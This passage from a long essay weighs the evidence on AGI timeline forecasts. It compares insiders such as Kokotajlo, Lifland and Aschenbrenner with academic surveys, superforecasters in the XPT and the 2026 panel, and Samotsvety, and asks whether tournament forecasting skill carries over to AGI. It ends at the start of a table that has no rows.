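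But these figures pool the company staff with the policy specialists, and the companies included start-ups as well as the leading labs. The survey also took about eight hours, so the busiest researchers may have declined. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may have much shorter timelines than the typical "industry professional", and surveys of this size may not detect the difference.

In 2023, 18 people at Conjecture, a smaller AI company, gave AGI dates in the *Conjecture internal survey*. Most said either 2030 or 2035. The public forecast on Metaculus was 2031 at the time and probably anchored their answers. So their dates weren't clearly earlier than those of outsiders, although 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, suspects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI.

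### Money, reputation and the executives

The outliers are the people who run the AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded the leaders' claims as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. An executive who is raising money has a reason to say that AGI is close, whether or not he believes it.

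Financial bias seems a weak objection in Kokotajlo's case. He put his OpenAI equity at risk so that he could criticise the company, then published a scenario in which a company much like it builds an AI that kills nearly everyone. A critic could answer that a frightening forecast also advertises how powerful the product is. And since he kept the equity, he may still gain when OpenAI's value rises. But someone willing to lose the money on principle is unlikely to slant a forecast to protect it.

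Kokotajlo's reputation is a more likely source of bias, because he now runs an organisation that became famous for an early date and changing his mind would hurt his standing. The project also has financial ties to AI. According to the AI Futures Project, its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. Vollmer handles operations and communications and gave feedback on the scenario, but he isn't one of the project's named forecasters.

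Against this, the project's forecasters have changed their dates when someone protecting a brand would have kept quiet. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their forecasts later over the course of 2025, while *AI 2027* was getting the most attention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

The same record gives some reason to worry about conformity. Its compiler picked the forecasters for their track records. Only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This may be reasonable, since they were reacting to the same AI models. But they also read one another, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

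### Outsiders may lean the other way

The outside experts used so far as a baseline have biases of their own. Academics told Field and colleagues that their culture rewards criticism and that they have watched AI researchers break promises for decades. One PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher recalled a fear in academic settings of losing funding for talking about it. An academic who privately expects AGI in 2032 therefore has reasons not to say so, and a company employee who expects it in 2060 may also keep quiet at work.

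Many academics may also not have given the question much thought. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, the answers implied a wait of 17 years. When they asked others how likely it was by fixed years, the answers implied a wait of 34. Researchers asked about machines doing every *task* gave 2047, while those asked about machines doing every *occupation* gave 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia also expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, a difference that is hard to explain by expertise.

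Lifland gives surveys like this little weight because he thinks most AI researchers don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job. That view is convenient for someone with shorter timelines, but the 69-year gap between the survey's dates for tasks and occupations supports it. Outside experts have also underestimated AI progress on shorter-range questions. Their forecasts of 2047 or 2050 are therefore a poor benchmark for measuring an insider's bias. Some of the difference between their forecasts and Kokotajlo's is probably due to their error, and nobody has worked out how much.

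### How other insiders' predictions turned out

Another way to look for insider bias is to check the dates insiders have given. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024 and published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, that June. He called AGI, by which he meant AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also forecast that models would overtake college graduates by 2025 or 2026, that spending on computing would accelerate towards trillion-dollar clusters, and that openly available models would fade as the leading companies guarded their methods.

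He did well on investment, which has exceeded his projections, and reasonably well on the models' abilities. He was wrong about open models. By the middle of 2026 the best Chinese ones trailed the leading American systems by perhaps three to six months, at a fraction of the price. His defenders correctly reply that the very best models are still proprietary, but his advice to treat them as state secrets depended on the gap staying wide. He also expected AI revenue to reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest estimate that March was about $60 billion. His main prediction, for something to happen by the end of 2027, is still open.

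Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't make clear whose code he meant, but the most charitable reading is code at companies like his own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even so, his forecast looks too early, since he had expected AI to be writing nearly all code by then. Amodei also said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", as Fortune reported, but the word "could" makes that forecast almost impossible to get wrong.

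OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had done so. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition and took the measurements itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that a human had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. Even so, OpenAI set its target about a year in advance and can make a decent case that it met it.

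An insider can most easily forecast their own company's roadmap, because the company can steer money and staff towards a goal it has announced. Aschenbrenner's clear miss was about what competitors would do. Amodei was too early about work his own engineers were doing, which is more worrying for people who trust insiders. Kokotajlo's dated scenario from his time at OpenAI was also too early. People remember these few famous predictions partly because they were bold, so they can't establish how much to discount an insider's date. The predictions suggest that insiders tend to err early, by a year or so on questions about the near future. Adding that to Kokotajlo's median would still put AGI around the end of the decade.

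### Who joined the AI Futures Project

The project's staff mostly came from organisations that were already worried about powerful AI. Larsen came from AI safety research and advocacy, Dean had held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Vollmer had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo, the project's founder, used to work. People who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had little reason to apply, and Kokotajlo little reason to hire them.

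Lifland fits this pattern less well. His median stayed years later than Kokotajlo's throughout the writing, so the project evidently did not require its staff to share the founder's date.

The AI Futures Project also sought criticism. It thanks Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of current AI methods, among its reviewers, and it offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It published the later dates that FutureSearch's forecasters gave. But the authors decide how to respond to reviewers' comments.

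The tabletop exercises did not test the project's dates. The project reports running more than 30 rounds, with players who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Every round begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and the players argue over what governments and companies would do next. Anyone who expects a superhuman coder in 2040 has to set that view aside to play, so the participation of hundreds of people is not evidence for or against the plausibility of 2027.

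### Samotsvety's forecasts, split by background

Samotsvety, Lifland's forecasting team, provides the only direct comparison of this kind for people in his circle. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he collected forecasts about AI from himself and ten other members. He worried about in-group bias, so he also calculated a separate result for the five who hadn't been "highly engaged" effective altruists before they joined. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. If that background makes people expect AGI sooner, the five should give later dates.

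| Question | All 11 members | The 5 not highly engaged before joining | Range across members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

AGI here meant AI that would transform the world about as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

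The five were slightly less inclined than the full eleven to expect AGI within 20 years and slightly more inclined to expect it by 2100. The gap was far larger on catastrophe, which the five thought less likely. Because the eleven include the five, the table understates the contrast with the other six. Working backwards gives the six very roughly 38% for AGI within 20 years and 53% for catastrophe, compared with 26% and 23% for the five.

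These are tiny samples. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecast on each question before averaging, and if he did the same for the smaller group, its figures rest on three people. If one of them changed their mind, the six-point gap on AGI could disappear. The five also weren't complete outsiders. The group had spent several weekly meetings going through a long report on the risk of AI seizing power, and several of the five had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. Some members had also joined through social connections. Lifland had expected plenty of scepticism about the report and was surprised when almost everyone put the risk at 5% or more. This could mean that the argument is good or that the group was already sympathetic.

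This limited comparison suggests that an effective altruist background makes forecasters more worried about AGI without making them expect it much sooner. If the authors' social circle biased *AI 2027*, it probably affected the ending in which humanity dies more than the dates.

The team's forecasts also changed over time by more than the two groups differed. Samotsvety (2023) met again on 21 January 2023 to update its timelines. This time it defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test, with judges trying to unmask it, against a top-5% human who can consult experts. The Future Matters newsletter issue *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in* gives the results as 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041. The 2022 figure for a similar date was 32%. The 18-point jump is three times the difference that background made, though the new definition may account for part of it. Samotsvety's median was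 then still well over a decade later than Kokotajlo's.

### The scenarios that readers never hear about

In 2020 a blogger called phylliidadev predicted on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. The reasoning was sensible enough, since people kept claiming that GPT-3 couldn't do something and then somebody would find a prompt that made it do that. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) revisits the prediction after the time had run out. Hardly anybody cites the post. If AGI had arrived in 2022, journalists would probably be introducing phylliidadev as the person who predicted it.

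Kokotajlo's scenario also had competitors. He wrote it for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, according to the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions two small workshops at which participants wrote stories about the future of AI, and links to some of the results. Without grades for the other stories, nobody can tell how many of them his outperformed.

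An invented example shows why the number of forecasters matters. Suppose 40 people published detailed AI scenarios in 2021, none of them had special insight, and each scenario had a 5% chance of looking mostly right five years later. The chance of at least one looking mostly right is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so readers in 2026 would probably hear about a forecaster whose impressive record was luck. With only five scenarios, the chance is 23%.

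If four of the 40 had insight, and each of those four had a 50% chance of success, on average two of them would succeed, along with 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 of the others. A reader who comes across a successful author should put the chance that the author has insight at 2 / 3.8, or about 53%, far above the initial 10%. But a reader who doesn't know about the other scenarios, and starts from even odds that the author has insight, will end up at 91%.

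Kokotajlo made many predictions, and getting more than half of them right by luck is much harder than getting a single date right by luck. But the predictions weren't independent. If you guessed in 2021 that language models would keep getting better as they grew and that people would pay for them, the predictions about spending, revenue, chatbots and hype more or less followed. So his record is closer to a few good calls with many consequences than to a long list of separate successes. Still, very few people wrote anything as detailed in 2021, which makes it more likely that he had real insight.

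Similar filtering affects the tournament credential. Whoever tops a leaderboard with many players has usually been lucky as well as good. Lifland's results are too consistent for luck to explain most of them, but his biography mentions the site where he ranked first and omits Good Judgment Open, where his record is less striking.

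## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to AGI

Lifland beat the INFER crowd on questions about visas, share prices and Chinese politics. Giving his AGI dates extra weight for that reason assumes that his skill carries over to a very different question. That is a reasonable starting assumption, because people who forecast well on one set of questions usually do well on the next. But researchers have mostly tested this on questions of the same kind, and the few studies that compare proven forecasters with subject experts on AI have mixed results.

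### Why AGI is an unusual question

Tournament forecasters soon learn the answers to their questions. After a few hundred questions, someone whose "90%" events happen only 75% of the time will notice and adjust. AGI forecasters have no base rate to start from and get only one result, perhaps decades later, so they could be badly overconfident for a whole career without ever getting a bad score.

People also disagree about what would count as AGI. It was easy to tell whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, but two careful people could look at the same AI system in 2032 and disagree about whether it qualifies.

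Most superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. As Karger and colleagues note, earlier research found that they stayed accurate over several years, so their skill is real, but it is skill at answering geopolitical questions with near deadlines.

In 2025, Alexander introduced Lifland to his readers as a superforecaster. In 2026, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement has put a lot of money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range of things these systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may well be right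 about the treaty, but AGI is outside the usual range too, so anyone who accepts his reason for ignoring the systems' forecasts should also give less weight to a human superforecaster's date for AGI, whether early or late.

### Accuracy at five, ten and twenty-five years

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock mostly asked for forecasts one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolates the base rate. Both groups were less accurate the further ahead they forecast.

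*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) followed up the remaining forecasts from that project, which reached 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked whose borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The researchers call nuclear status and borders "slow-motion variables" because they rarely change. They chose lists of countries where between 5% and 25% would change over 25 years, so that the questions were neither trivial nor hopelessly hard.

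| Topic | Cases that changed within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score | Growth in error per year of distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Lower scores are better, and the scores average over all three distances. Specialists clearly beat the others on nuclear weapons, mainly because they were better at predicting which countries would get them. On borders, specialist knowledge didn't help, and the error grew two and a half times as fast.

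Forecasters still had some skill after 25 years. At that distance, the study's fitted lines put a non-specialist's score at about 0.08 on nuclear weapons and 0.155 on borders. Someone who knew the overall rates of 12% and 23% in advance, and gave every country that figure, would have done worse, scoring about 0.105 and 0.174. The lines fit the data loosely, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can say anything useful about events decades away.

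The study is small, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They answered quickly, on a scale with steps of 10 points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also got the bomb, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had broken out.

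It is also unclear which of the researchers' topics AGI resembles. A weapons programme takes years and needs equipment that outsiders can watch for, which may be why the specialists did well. AI progress has visible inputs too, such as spending and computing power. But the forecasters had a list of about twenty suspect countries and knew what a nuclear test looks like, while AGI has no comparable list of past cases. The researchers also chose their topics to give forecasters a "sporting chance".

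Older long-range forecasts don't settle whether forecasting skill carries over to AGI, because many are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives some examples from the 1970s and 1980. One said that the world's population would grow by 55%, to 6.35 billion, between 1975 and 2000. That is easy to check, and it was a few percent too high. Another said that by 2000 a particular satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates". Grading it requires knowing what happened to the system and what the forecasters would have accepted as a gigabit rate. Most AGI forecasts are hard to score in the same way.

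### What superforecasters said about AI in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest direct comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

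One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, questions across many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an old Atari game in 100 hours of play or less. Another asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. These are the median answers, from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

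| Group | System passing the four tests, 50% likely by | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The last row is based on only nine answers to the date question and five to the Bostrom question, because participants chose which questions to answer. About thirty superforecasters answered each of the two.

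The superforecasters' percentages are easier to read as yearly chances. If an event has the same chance f every year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 1% yearly chance adds up to 63% over a century. The superforecasters' forecasts for the Bostrom event work out to about 0.1% a year up to 2030, 1.1% a year from then to 2050, and 2.3% a year after that. They expected AGI this century but saw almost no chance of it within eight years.

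Their answers also changed a lot with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. That is a higher bar than the four tests, so 13% by 2070 doesn't in itself contradict 50% by 2060. But about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They also put the chance of a year of world economic growth above 15% at about 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, which can't be right, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, with 16% and 10%.

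People who are careful about probability on ordinary questions wouldn't normally make that mistake. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range numbers "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts. Given the nuclear results, the paper goes too far in suggesting that long-range forecasting is futile, but its description suits these answers quite well. The survey paid nothing for accuracy. For the tournament's long-range questions, the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

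Hadshar also explained some of the disagreement. The research group Epoch had published a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The model's median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the XPT experts' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The biggest cause of the gap was the growth in spending on the largest training runs. Epoch assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11%.

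The superforecasters expected the computing for the largest AI experiment to cost $35 million in 2024. Growing at 11% a year, that reaches only about $65 million in 2030. According to Collier, training runs had already passed $100 million by the end of 2023. Some of the teams had argued that costs seemed stuck around $10 million and that companies might soon decide such spending was unwise. Epoch drew on research that appeared after the tournament closed, so the comparison is a bit unfair to the forecasters. But a 29-year difference in the date came from a few facts about one industry, and a good record in geopolitics gives little help in judging those.

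### How the 2022 forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how the superforecasters and the experts did. Both groups underestimated progress on the four AI questions, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Three of these questions asked about scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

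| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achieved score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Achieved score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Achieved score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, were therefore 0.95 and 0.84. Both are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' score is only slightly better, but they gave the event 3.7 times the probability, so a reader who began with equal trust in the two groups' pictures of AI should now favour the experts' picture by 3.7 to 1.

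Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent. All four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so anyone who got that right would have done better on all of them. The fair figure is somewhere between 3.7 and 65 to 1, probably much nearer 3.7.

The experts' advantage could also have come from a general expectation of rapid change. They expected more progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over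 all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts in each field may have known more about it, but they also seem to have been more optimistic, and AI happened to be the field where optimism in 2022 made forecasts more accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Tournament forecasters learn that most dramatic things don't happen, which serves them well on most questions, but a lot of dramatic things happened in AI between 2022 and 2025. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual's, but there is no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The trend rule's performance gives some support to Lifland's habit of starting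 from METR's chart, though he still has to choose which of several curves to extend.

An earlier contest supports the same conclusion, but accounts of it conflict. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict AI test scores, and he later repeated the exercise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters, who came from the platform Hypermind, underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. In the second year the machine learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the opposite, that experts underpredicted even more than forecasters. The first account is more convincing because it breaks down the results by group and year, while the sentence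 the second quotes as evidence only compares progress with what "forecasters expected". In both accounts, almost everyone guessed too low.

### The 2026 panel

The best recent evidence of what proven forecasters think is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought about 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their chance of AGI by 2065 falls from 75% to about 60%, so their unconditional median is somewhere in the late 2050s.

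The panel's standard, matching a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, is also high. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mentions an even stricter test, beating top human performance at the vast majority of non-physical work. Most panelists must agree that an AI has met the panel's standard, so a forecaster who expects an AI to meet it in 2035 could give a later date if they expect the panelists to be slow to agree.

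The Institute used a similar question in 2025. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it reported the answers as though they were probabilities. *A major flaw* (2025) criticised the question, partly because even its slow scenario seemed close to AGI. A forecast of the vote can differ greatly from a probability. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects the panel to be nearly unanimous either way, should think the most likely vote for "rapid" is close to zero. The Institute corrected its report. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

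The panelists also forecast the record for METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

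A horizon of 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubles every 7 months, METR's long-run figure, and to about 6.4 hours if it doubles every 4 months, the pace since 2024. The panelists' mistaken answers match the slower trend, whatever method they used. The superforecasters' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress.

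The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier survey wave, reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a fair reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. AI systems have repeatedly done better on tests than forecasters expected, but the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, and success on benchmarks could come well before AI can do all of them.

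The superforecasters have at least changed their minds. Their median was 2060 for the four tests in 2022 and 2047 for a harder milestone in 2026. These were different questions and partly different people, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that a group's average can move merely because its membership changed. The panel offers a cleaner comparison. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts moved up by 0.20 on average and the superforecasters by 0.39, to 7.89, close to the experts' 8.06. Good forecasters update on new evidence, and they do seem to do so on AGI too, but this means that their AGI dates follow public news about AI.

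### Good forecasters who disagree about AGI

In January 2023, less than three months after the XPT closed, Lifland's team, Samotsvety, updated its forecast to a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed. The two questions differ, and ChatGPT came out between the forecasts. But another XPT question asked when an AI would pass a set of four tests, and a hard Turing test was central to both that set and Samotsvety's definition of AGI. The XPT superforecasters' median for that question was 2060, while Samotsvety's median for AGI was 2041. Several Samotsvety members are superforecasters themselves.

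Ted Sanders is an even more awkward case because he has both credentials that the AI Futures Project advertises. In 2023 he was a research engineer at OpenAI. He had placed first of about 1,000 in a 2014 Hypermind contest on American economic growth and 15th of about 10,000 sign-ups in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament, though he notes that most of them dropped out. He had also won about $4,200 in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. In November 2023, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI replacing 99% of remote jobs by 2027 at about 50%.

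Much of this gap comes from the definition. The essay is about AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work, and that companies have already deployed at scale. Its two authors multiply ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
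| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 0.4% |

Someone who cares only about whether the software will exist should look at the 24%. A long chain of steps also pushes any answer down. Ten steps that are each 90% likely give only 35%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover the different routes to AGI. But even 24% by 2043 is a long way from 50% by 2027, and Sanders had access to OpenAI and a scored record when he wrote it. (He says that nothing in the essay draws on the company's non-public information.)

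These are the forecasts of people or groups with proven records, together with the milestone each had in mind:

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | One AI passes four set tests | Median 2060 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test | Median 2041 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost | 0.4% by 2043 |
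| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI | Median 2031 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Lifland's date of 2031 is 16 years earlier than the 2047 date of the panel's superforecasters, who had an extra year of evidence. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. If a good tournament record were enough reason to believe someone's AGI date, a reader would have to believe both dates. A good record is a reason to take all of these forecasters seriously, but they all have one, so it doesn't help a reader choose between them. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines have become slightly shorter, which moves them further from the superforecasters' date.

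Ranking the proven forecasters by accuracy also helps little. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, compared their views on long-term risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero. The analysis covered catastrophes by 2100, not the date of AGI, and 38 questions may be too few to separate good forecasters from very good ones. Still, if the best short-range forecasters shared some insight about the distant future, you'd expect at least a weak correlation.

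### Skill and knowledge of AI together

A defender of Lifland can accept all this and reply that he isn't a typical superforecaster. Superforecasters in 2022 misjudged AI because most of them didn't follow it closely, as the spending forecasts show. AI researchers often know the technology but have never practised turning what they know into probabilities, which may be why their surveys give dates for tasks and for occupations that are 69 years apart. Perhaps neither ability is enough alone, and someone who has both will do much better.

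Steinhardt's contest fits this idea. He is a machine learning researcher who made careful numerical predictions, and he was among the best calibrated. The machine learning researchers also improved after a year of feedback, which is how people usually learn to forecast. Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, have outperformed superforecasters on the course of AI. He belongs to that group, so he has a stake in the claim, but results on the XPT's four AI questions support it.

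However, this evidence doesn't clearly separate knowledge of AI from enthusiasm about it. People who follow AI closely also tend to expect fast progress, and progress has been fast since 2021, so an enthusiast with no forecasting skill would have beaten a cautious superforecaster on most AI questions. Telling knowledge from enthusiasm requires questions that enthusiasts get wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had some, such as the chip factories and the split internet, and he got those wrong. Sanders had both forecasting skill and knowledge of AI and forecast a very late date for AGI, so the combination doesn't reliably produce an early one.

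Lifland's INFER questions can't show whether his skill carries over to AGI, because those in his published record aren't about what an AI system would be able to do. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how far AI would speed up its own progress if it reached certain results. Those are the right two groups to compare, but conditional forecasts can be scored only once their conditions are met, and 18 people is a very small sample.

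*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes a better test, a running tournament on AI questions that close in 6 to 24 months. To answer the question about Lifland, it would need three groups: superforecasters who don't follow AI, AI researchers who don't forecast, and people who do both. It should ask about revenue, chip factories, regulation and adoption as well as test scores, so that someone who always predicts rapid change loses points on some questions. The organisers should also score a simple extension of the current trend, because a forecaster who can't beat it adds little. Participants should state an AGI date at the start, so that readers can later check whether the more accurate people gave earlier or later dates.

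How long it would take to detect an advantage depends on its size. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear specialists beat the others by 0.40 standard deviations per question, and the border specialists differed from the others by 0.08. An edge of 0.40 would stand out from chance after about 25 independent questions, since (2 / 0.40)² = 25, while an edge of 0.08 would need more than 600. The outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so the real numbers would be higher, and a small edge might take many years to detect.

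Even a clear win on two-year forecasts would not test accuracy over the longer period until AGI. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, on the topic where specialists already had an edge at short range, accuracy fell more slowly as forecasts reached further ahead. If that pattern holds for AI, a forecaster who reliably beats others on questions about the next year deserves more trust on questions about the next decade. But the study compared only two topics.

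The XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The result will be informative only if he has, because the AI experts gave that outcome a 9% chance, nine times the superforecasters' 1%. If he hasn't, the result will barely favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99% chance, only 1.09 times the experts' 91%.

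## How the forecasts have fared since April 2025

*AI 2027* put dates on many events in 2025 and 2026, so people can check it long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, concluded that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

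### How to compute a pace

The pace is the time something took in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. On this measure, the pace was two divided by six, or about 33% of the scenario's speed.

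These are some of the other measures:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
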